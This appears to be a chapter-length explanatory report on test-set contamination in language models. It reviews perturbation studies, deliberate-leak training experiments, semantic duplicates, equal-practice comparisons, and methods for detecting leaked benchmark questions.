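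In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared small changes to a question that let the original solution method still work with small changes that stop it from working. They started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public set of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each problem. The simple variant can be solved by the original method, while the hard variant needs a different and more difficult one. Both variants stay close to the original wording and have a new answer.

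One original problem seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random, and asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give talks in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit together, but the second speaker must also be in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, sometimes by treating the new condition as the old one and answering 1/12.

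| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The first three are early reasoning models, much weaker than those of 2026. They lost almost nothing under simple changes and about 15 points under hard ones. People would probably lose points on the hard variants too, because these need more advanced mathematics, but Huang and colleagues did not measure how many points people lose.

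MATH is divided into training problems, which developers may train on, and test problems, which they should not. Comparing results on the two sets can help detect memorized problems. The score of one older model, MetaMath-13B, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% when the simple changes were made to training problems, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% when they were made to test problems. The model had apparently memorized particular training problems and learned little that helped with their variants.

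The three reasoning models show no such pattern under hard changes. They lost an average of 14.8 points on the training problems and 15.7 on the test problems. Memorizing the training problems therefore does not explain their lower scores, unless they had memorized the test problems equally well. That is possible because both sets are public.

Huang and colleagues read a sample of 20 wrong answers and estimated that memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's errors on the hard variants. The 95% interval is wide, from 22% to 61%, because the sample is small. They use "memorization" to mean applying a learned technique without checking whether it still suits the problem. A model could learn to do this from ordinary textbooks, even if no test questions leaked into its training data.

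Golsefid found similar behavior when questions had an impossible premise. The models o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini pointed out the problem in only 7 to 8% of cases. In the rest, they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number.

Small changes can also lower scores on coding tests. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing test, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. In a November 2026 replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with overfitting to familiar tasks. Some of the loss could also come from the altered tasks being harder, and there are no results from programmers on both versions to check this.

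### What makes a variant valid

Someone has to solve every altered question again. If 5% of the variants have a wrong answer key, even a perfect model will seem to lose 5 points. Huang and colleagues had a second person check each answer, then reviewed every question where o1-mini's answer differed from the key. This review catches many mistakes, but not those where the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the change adds an irrelevant fact, the checker also has to decide whether a sensible reader might use it. Models can't yet judge this reliably. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, one model approved 12% of the additions and another 36%, and their agreement beyond chance was low (a kappa of 0.32).

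The variant should also be as difficult as the original, with numbers of similar size and the same number of steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately made questions harder in one experiment. They took a question about a phone call whose price drops after ten minutes and added a second price drop, then a discount on large bills. With two such additions per question, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly higher than it had without them. The experiment shows which models can handle longer problems, but Gemma's drop is not evidence that it had memorized the shorter ones, since a student would also make more mistakes on the longer versions.

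A human control, like the one for the Polish exams, would show how much harder the variants are. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change. That may be true, but they did not test any pupils, and people also miscopy numbers and make arithmetic mistakes.

Even a variant that passes these checks cannot show whether a model remembered the original or is easily thrown off by changes of that kind. To separate the two, a researcher can make the same alterations to comparable questions that have never been public. A model cannot have memorized those, so any fall on them must have another cause. The difference between the two falls estimates the effect of memory:

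memory effect = (public original − public variant) − (private original − private variant)

Suppose altering the questions lowers a model's score from 90% to 80% on public questions and from 86% to 79% on private ones. The 7-point drop on the private questions can't come from memory of the originals, so memory might explain only the remaining 3 points of the drop on the public ones. A researcher who tested only the public questions might attribute all 10 points to a leak.

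The studies described here make only part of this comparison. Akimitsu altered private problems but no public ones, while Huang and colleagues compared two sets that were both public. A full comparison also needs many questions, because it compares two drops in score, each measured with error. If 13% of results change between versions, as in the earlier example of paired questions, reliably detecting a memory effect of 5 points takes about 800 questions in each set.

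A memory effect near zero would not rule out a leak either. A model that has trained on the original question may have learned enough to solve its variants too, which would inflate its scores on both. Researchers can measure how often this happens by deliberately training a model on the original questions and testing it on reworded ones.

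## Training models on leaked questions deliberately

Nobody outside the company that made a model can retrain it without the questions that may have leaked. Researchers can run that experiment on models of their own. They train one model with the test questions in its data and another without them, keep everything else the same, and give both the same exam:

gain from the leak = score with the leak − score without it

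The researchers give both models the same questions and otherwise treat both models alike, so the difference can't come from a harder exam or from tuning.

Another design takes less compute because it needs only one model. Researchers train the model on a random part of the exam, then compare its scores on the leaked and held-out questions. Random selection makes the two parts about equally hard. But training on the leaked questions can also raise the model's score on the held-out ones, and the comparison misses that gain, which can be large.

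### Copies of a mathematics test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with solutions. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so models of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

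With up to about 10 copies, the models scored close to the clean baseline, which was near zero. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. On both versions, models trained on as many as 316 copies solved at most two of 5,000 problems (0.04%), so they had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere.

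This is strong evidence about these models but weaker about larger ones. Without leaked data, models of this size can't solve MATH problems at all, so training on the leaked solutions had little existing ability to build on.

One hundred copies is not a general threshold either. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training text and 21% of the smallest's. They would make up about 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens reportedly used to train Llama 3 70B.

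A single copy of the test in the training data made its text more predictable to nearly all the models than any amount of clean training would have, according to a curve that the researchers fitted to their clean models and extended to unlimited computing power. The models were small, so this is a long extrapolation. The single copy hardly changed the scores. A model can therefore show signs of having seen a test without scoring higher on it, as the Llemma models did on GSM8K.

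#### Why random sampling breaks memorized solutions

At the lowest temperature, a model always writes the most likely next token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks another, and a model that is only reciting may not find its way back. The chance of reciting a solution of *T* tokens without a slip is the product of the chances for each token:

*P*(*T*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ

If a model has a 99% chance of reproducing each token, it recites a full 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one less than 2% of the time. Heavily contaminated models often became more certain of each token as the solution went on. If that certainty grows fast enough, *P*(*T*), the probability of reciting all *T* tokens, levels off above zero, and the model can recite even very long solutions.

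Scores barely changed up to a temperature of 0.56. Raising it to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models trained on 10 copies or fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that testers could use this difference to detect leaks. But the clean models in this experiment had almost no ability to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall, and nobody knows how well the method would separate memory from skill in a model that has both.

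### How leaks fade

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues used the single-model design with a mix of questions from seven tests, including MMLU and ARC-Easy. They held out 10,000 questions and added others to the training data between 4 and 144 times. The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by an influential 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla.

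| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Training on four copies of the multiple-choice tests raised scores by 6 to 16 points, whereas training on 10 copies of MATH had almost no effect. The answer format probably explains much of this difference. Weak memorization is enough to answer a multiple-choice question, because the model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, but on MATH it has to write a whole solution.

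Further training on new text weakened the effect. Twelve copies of the leaked questions raised the smallest model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable effect at 15 times that amount. In another run, the researchers put all the leaked questions early in training, and after five more Chinchilla amounts of new text, even 144 copies made no difference. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of adding new text, the effect stopped fading.

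Comparing scores on leaked and held-out questions misses any gain that spreads to the held-out ones. Bordt and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They added four tests, four times each, to the training data of a partly trained version of the open model OLMo-7B, then compared it with the original. Scores rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

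Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If γ is the learning rate (the size of each update) and λ is the strength of the decay, the share of an early update that survives is

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × …

with one factor for each later step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, about 5% survives after 100,000 steps. In experiments with the smallest model, leaks faded even faster than this. The researchers estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data, assuming a typical decay setting that they could not confirm.

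A model has less time to forget questions that leak late in training, and fine-tuning is usually the last stage. But fine-tuning can also make a model forget questions that leaked earlier. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test got better at predicting the test solutions, while models that had trained on more copies got worse. Most of the fine-tuned models improved on altered problems they had never seen, so they were learning something general while forgetting what they had memorized. A drop in score after fine-tuning can therefore be a sign that a model is forgetting leaked questions.

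### Larger models and a clean test year

The largest of these experiments used translation. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They removed test sentences already in the data and trained a clean model. They then continued training from partly trained versions of it, adding test material in different amounts and at different times.

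The leaked test was the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation contest. Leaking both the original sentences and their translations raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was 2.5 times as large as in the smaller model. Leaking only the originals or only the translations had a small and inconsistent effect.

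Size may not fully explain that difference. Both models trained on the same amount of text, which gave the smaller one about 325 tokens per parameter and the larger one about 41. The smaller model should therefore have forgotten more, based on Bordt's results.

Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the method of comparing test years. They gave the clean and contaminated models the 2024 edition, which had not leaked. On average, the leak raised scores by up to 26 points more on the 2023 edition than on the 2024 one. The clean model took both editions too, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. A new test year can therefore reveal a leak of exact test material.

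Leaked copies concentrated in one part of training raised scores sharply, but later training partly undid the gain. The most lasting effect came from copies spread throughout training, which is how test sentences leak when the same page appears on many websites. For three languages otherwise missing from the training data, even 100 copies had no measurable effect, which suggests that a model needs some ability in a language before a leak can help it.

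### Duplicates in different words

A developer can search the training data for the test's exact wording and delete any matches. Spiesberger and colleagues examined what such searches miss in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its earlier training data for semantic duplicates of problems from two programming tests, MBPP (short Python exercises) and a set of CodeForces contest problems.

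The researchers first used a program to represent each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. For each test question, they took the closest matches from each part of the training data, and language models judged whether learning to solve a match would be enough to solve the question. The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76% of the CodeForces problems.

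One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data is to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

The MBPP result is robust, since about 90% of its questions had a duplicate as their single closest match. Only 28% of the CodeForces problems did, so the overall CodeForces figure depends more on the judges. A problem counts if any of its 100 or more matches is a duplicate, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per match would flag 63% of problems that had none. The researchers used a second, stronger judge to reduce false alarms, and the first judge also missed many real duplicates.

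The definition is also broad. In 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP ones, the two texts posed different problems that use the same method. A textbook chapter that teaches the method could count as a duplicate too, though few people would say that a student who had read it had seen the exam.

Standard filters removed few of these semantic duplicates. The researchers rebuilt the filtering methods described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5, Olmo 3 and several others. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, the combined methods removed 0.6%. Even if a developer reports removing test questions from its training data, semantic duplicates may remain.

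### Gains on questions that had not leaked

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test and scored it on both halves. They used MBPP and two reasoning tests, MuSR (here, murder mysteries with two suspects each) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They also gave the model a related test to see whether any gains carried over. In the table, the semantic duplicates for MuSR are the most heavily altered version, and those for ZebraLogic are paraphrases.

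| Training data | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
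| MBPP, semantic | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on mysteries for which it had seen no duplicate. Someone who compared only the two halves after training on exact duplicates would find a gap of 0.6 points and conclude that the leak had almost no effect.

The other tests gave mixed results. Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, and one heavily altered set lowered the scores on both halves by more than 8 points. ZebraLogic is also a poor test of the idea because about half of it was already in Olmo 3's training data.

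The evidence that the gains were shallow is weaker than the evidence that they spread. The related test for MuSR used harder detective stories, on which Olmo 3 scored barely above guessing, so a modest improvement might not have shown up. For ZebraLogic, the researchers used ARC-Challenge, which tests science rather than logic. The closest match was for MBPP, which they paired with HumanEval, another programming test. Training on semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, so that gain was not shallow by their own definition.

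It is also unclear whether duplication caused the gain on MuSR. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for the training questions, and Olmo 3 scored about 4 to 5 points lower when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead. Training on the existing texts closest to MuSR did not help, but the researchers had found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in those data. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of practice with murder mysteries. Since both halves improved equally, newly written mysteries with good solutions would probably have worked just as well.

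#### A more realistic dose

In the main experiment, the model trained only on duplicates. A second experiment mixed duplicates with ordinary fine-tuning data. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They used that rate for 125 MuSR mysteries, including four semantic duplicates of each among 10,000 training examples, and trained the model on the full set ten times.

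| Model | Clean training, other half | With duplicates, other half | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

All three gains were statistically significant, though Olmo 3's was only narrowly so. Halfway through, Olmo 3 had shown no gain, and part of its final gain came from the clean model getting worse.

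This amount of duplication is realistic for short programming exercises, which are common online, but not for MuSR, which has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data. For the half of the questions without duplicates, the total amount of practice also matters more than the rate per question, and the 500 added mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The experiment shows that a small share of exam-style practice can raise scores on unseen questions by about 10 points, but not how much of that practice a typical commercial model has had.

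### Why rewording removed the gains in one experiment

The effect of a leak disappeared in Schaeffer's models when the wording changed, but in Spiesberger's it extended to entirely different questions. Three differences in design probably account for most of this discrepancy.

Spiesberger's models were at least 20 times as large as the largest of Schaeffer's and had already learned to read and follow a story. They were trained on the duplicates during fine-tuning, after most of their training, while Schaeffer's models were trained on them while learning language from scratch. Schaeffer's models were also trained on MATH's own solutions, whereas Olmo 3 was trained on detailed reasoning by a much stronger model, which it could imitate on a new mystery.

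The tests also differ in how varied their questions are. MuSR mysteries all come from one template, with suspects who have a means, a motive and an opportunity, so a method that works on one tends to work on the next, while MATH covers many subjects. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### What a new test year can miss

These results affect how to interpret the checks described so far. The table shows what to expect from three models with the same high score on a published exam.

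| Reason for the high score | Reworded or renumbered questions | New year of the same exam | Different exam in the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized text | Low | Low | Low |
| Shallow generalization | High | High | Low |
| Broad ability | High | High | High |

Comparing scores between exam years can miss shallow generalization. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on forty years of AIME problems with worked solutions. Its score might rise by 10 points on both the old papers and next February's, so the comparison would show no drop.

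A second exam in the same subject is therefore needed, and it must meet some conditions that Spiesberger's related tests did not. Its style must be different, and the model must score well above chance on it but still have room to improve. An obscure exam is better, because a developer who has prepared a model for one famous mathematics test has probably prepared it for the others.

### Practising for the test task

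If practice with exam-style questions can raise a score this much, two models' scores may differ mainly because of how much practice each has had. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this practice *training on the test task*, which means using knowledge of a test to choose training data, without necessarily including the test's questions. They don't regard it as cheating, since developers want models that answer questions well and practice is a sensible way to get them.

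*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to select training data that resembles chosen tests. The method compares 10 million web documents with examples from the tests, trains a program to predict which other documents are similar, and keeps the best matches for training. Even the top documents resembled the test examples only moderately, so a search for leaked questions would find little.

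Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 open models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices. They fitted the formula

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *c* is the point at which models start to beat chance. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

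The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare the models for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

The researchers checked the method by creating a difference themselves. They gave practice to some copies of the older models but not others, and the copies with practice led by 9 and 22 points. The leads disappeared after all the copies received a further round of equal practice.

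Another check suggests that the newer models had not simply memorized MMLU. The usual scoring method for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, measures the probability a model gives each answer as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones under this method. When the researchers listed the options under letters, as MMLU does, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. The questions were the same, so the advantage came from handling the format.

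The newer models' lead could have vanished after equal practice even if they had learned real arithmetic from better data, because 600,000 practice problems could have taught the older models the same thing. So its disappearance does not prove that the lead was worthless. The result shows that a fairly small amount of practice can produce a lead of this size. Users may still prefer a model that already has the skill.

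#### Equal practice as a way to compare models

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this remedy to 61 open models and 24 tests. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model on that test's training questions. They measured agreement between two tests with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

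The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there were no ties, two tests agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of their earlier disagreement therefore probably came from unequal preparation.

Agreement also rose between unrelated subjects, such as mathematics and medicine (from 0.59 to 0.77). The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after they had all received this training, the rankings may have mostly reflected their general ability. So the higher agreement is not evidence that the mathematics tests measure a separate mathematical ability.

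The three researchers say their method measures a model's potential after further training, not how well the released version works. That suits a company choosing a model to adapt, but not someone who will use the model as released. Testers must also be able to train the models, so outsiders can't apply the method freely to commercial ones. The method also needs a set of training questions, which many exams lack.

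*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the last problem. Each model gets one example from the test, then practises on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. This also made the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA more similar. But because the models are scored on the same questions they practised on, the scores can help rank them but can't show how well any model would do on unseen questions.

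## Searching for leaked questions in models and training data

Experiments with deliberate leaks show how much a leak can raise a score, but not whether a particular released model was trained on a test. To find out, researchers search the training data or look for traces of the questions in the model. The table lists five common methods.

| Method | What the researcher needs | What suggests a leak |
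|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of words | The training data | The data contain a run of words from the question |
| Least likely words (Min-K%) | The probability the model gives each word of a supplied text | Even the question's most surprising words get fairly high probabilities |
| Published order | The probability the model gives a long supplied text | The model gives the published order of questions a higher probability than shuffled orders |
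| Half-shown question | The model's replies | The model writes the missing part word for word |
| Running on | Raw text from the model, with no stop after the answer | The model writes other test questions that were not in its prompt |

### Matching runs of words

The usual method is to search the training data for runs of consecutive words, called *n-grams*, that also appear in a test question. The developers of GPT-4, PaLM and Llama 2 used it, according to Arena, which publishes a ranking of models.

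The length of the run affects which copies a search finds. Without its options, the tank question has 22 words, so it contains ten overlapping runs of 13 words and three of 20. Suppose a web page copies the question but writes "drains" instead of "removes". A search for 13-word runs still finds the page, because the run that starts at "15 litres" is unchanged, but a search for 20-word runs misses it, because all three include the changed word. A search for runs of any length will miss most semantic duplicates, and very short runs also cause false alarms, because phrases such as "after how many minutes" appear in many unrelated problems.

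A match doesn't show that the answer leaked either. Reading tests often quote passages from websites, and a model may have trained on the passage without seeing the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of its tests. Leaving out the flagged questions usually barely changed the score. The researchers concluded that either their search had flagged too much or leaks had little effect.

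*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a small model trained by its authors. On the reading test DROP, the model scored 85.5 on 2,960 questions whose text mostly matched the training data in runs of 13 tokens, and 81.1 on 5,904 questions with little or no match. They considered this difference significant, but it was not significant when matches had to be 20 tokens long. Even if leaks caused the whole difference, leaving out the questions with substantial matches would lower the overall score by only 1.2 points.

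The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers treated every question as independent, although DROP's questions are grouped by passage. If accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, as in Miller's figures, their four test results would shrink from 2.5 to 4.9 standard errors down to 0.8 to 1.6, all below their threshold of 2.

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so some search the web for test questions instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched for 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% for which the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs. This is an indirect measure, because a page online today may not have been in any model's training data. They also estimate that leaks add about 4 points to MMLU scores, but they got this figure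 by multiplying accuracy by the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4, which assumes the size of the effect instead of measuring it.

### How predictable the test is

Training on a text raises the probability that a model gives to its words. The average probability is a poor sign of a leak, though, because plain, conventional writing is predictable even to a model that has never seen it. The Min-K% method therefore looks only at the least likely words, on the assumption that an unseen text will usually contain a few surprises:

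Min-K% score = average of ln *p* over the *K*% of tokens with the lowest probability *p*

For a question of 20 tokens and *K* = 20, the score depends on four tokens. The score is −4.6 if the model gives each of them a probability of 1%, and −1.6 if training on the question has raised those probabilities to 20%.

No particular detection score proves a leak. The researcher needs comparable questions that the model cannot have seen, and if those are newer or written in a different style, the method may detect that difference instead. It can also raise a false alarm on a routine question with no surprising words, or miss a question that appeared once among trillions of words. Even a correct detection may have little bearing on the exam score, since likelihood was only weakly related to how far scores fell on GSM1k.

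*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that puts other examples from the same dataset before a question and measures how the model's confidence changes. It does not compare the test with other texts. If the model has not seen the dataset, the examples usually raise its confidence by showing it what kind of text to expect. If the model has memorized the dataset, they may disrupt its recall and lower its confidence.

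#### The published order

A test file has an order, and a model that trained on the whole file may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. In its simplest form, a researcher measures the probability the model gives to the whole test in its published order, then shuffles the questions *m* times and measures each shuffled version. If *b* of the shuffled versions are more likely than the published one, then

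*p*-value = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1 in 100, so stronger evidence needs more shuffles, which takes a lot of computing. A faster version splits the test into about 50 groups of neighbouring questions. It compares the published order with the average of the shuffled orders within each group, then checks whether the differences are above zero overall.

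The researchers tried the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten leaked tests, mostly of about 1,000 questions. The method reliably detected tests that appeared at least ten times in the training data and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread leaks.

If the published order is random, the researcher can set the risk of a false alarm in advance, which the other methods here do not allow. But many exams are not in random order. If questions on one topic are grouped together, each makes the words in the next easier to predict, so a model that has never seen the exam may also assign that order a higher probability. This could have affected *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to models with about 7 billion parameters and flagged all except the base version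 of Gemma. One of the benchmarks involved, XQUAD, has several questions about each passage. However, grouping should have affected the base version of Gemma too, so it probably does not explain every result.

The method misses a leak if the developer shuffled the questions before training or if the questions leaked one at a time through forums. It also needs the model's probabilities for long texts that the researcher supplies, and many commercial services don't provide these probabilities.

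### Finishing a half-shown question

Anyone who can type a prompt can show a model the start of a test question and see whether it writes the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models known for its mathematics scores. One problem in MATH-500, a 500-question part of the MATH test set, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then solved it. (The answer is 7.)

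The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B completed a question exactly. AIME 2025 and the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench came out after both models.

| Test | Qwen, 80% shown | Qwen, 60% shown | Qwen, 40% shown | Llama, 80% shown | Llama, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
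| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The newer tests show how often false alarms occur. With 80% of the question visible, Qwen completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, although it could not have trained on that exam. AIME problems often end in stock phrases, such as a request for *m* + *n*, which a model can write without having seen the problem. With 60% visible, Qwen completed none of the AIME 2025 problems but still completed six of the 30 from AIME 2024. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

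There is very strong evidence that MATH-500 questions leaked into Qwen's training data. Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the questions after seeing only 60% of their text, while Llama correctly answered 2.4%. These figures do not show how much the leak raised Qwen's ordinary MATH-500 score, since Qwen might have solved many of the same problems without it.

#### Rewards at random

The leak also affects research that uses MATH-500 to judge training methods. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning could raise Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score even when it rewarded answers at random, while Llama gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and attributed the gain mainly to the leak. When they trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic that it could not have seen before, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

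Long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of newness. Newly written competition problems would have been a better control. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the score it already reached without the standard chat formatting.

#### Filling in a missing word

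Hiding only a small part of a question makes false alarms much more likely. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for MMLU questions, and also tested whether models could fill in one blanked-out word in each question or, separately, one hidden wrong option. They counted a question as contaminated if the model restored the word exactly or matched at least half the words of the option. This rule flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions across six models, about five times the share that the web search flagged.

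The researchers compared the missing-word results with picking a word at random from the dictionary. But someone could fill in the blank in "A pump removes 15 litres a minute. After how many ___ is the tank one-quarter full?" without having seen the question before. Unlike Wu and colleagues, the researchers didn't try the test on new questions, so it is unknown what share of the restored words came from ordinary guessing. Exact reproduction of the wrong option, which averaged 14.2%, is better evidence of a leak.

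DeepSeek-R1 never restored a word or an option exactly, but it partially matched 76.6% of the options. The researchers interpret this as a special kind of memorization. A scoring problem seems more likely, because this strong model scored only 29.2% on ordinary MMLU questions in the same study, which is close to guessing.

### Letting a model run on

In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a stricter method, in which the prompt contained no part of the questions the model might recall. The researchers tested four open *base models*, which developers have not yet fine-tuned to hold conversations. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one test question. A base model tends to answer and then continue the pattern with another question, so testers normally cut it off after the answer. The researchers instead let it write on to a length limit and compared the text with the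 rest of the test.

A question counted as leaked only if the model had written the whole question, either all its options or its passage, and the correct answer together. The text could differ from the original in capitals and spacing but not in wording. For GSM8K, the final number had to match, but the working did not have to.

The clearest examples came from Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. After answering the first question of GSM8K, about duck eggs, it wrote out the next two questions in the file with their worked solutions. On HumanEval, both ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced a problem, including the misspelling "examble". The table shows the share of questions found leaked on seven of the 20 tests, and each model's average over all 20. OpenBookQA has 500 elementary science questions, and GPQA-Main is the 448-question set that GPQA Diamond is drawn from.

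| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| **Average score** | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
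| **Average, leaked questions marked wrong** | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

A model is very unlikely to produce a whole question with its options and answer by chance, so ERNIE had almost certainly trained on these tests. The exception is WinoGrande, whose questions come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can write the other, so *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does not treat WinoGrande matches as leaks, but it still marks them wrong in the adjusted average. These matches account for about a third of DeepSeek's small drop.

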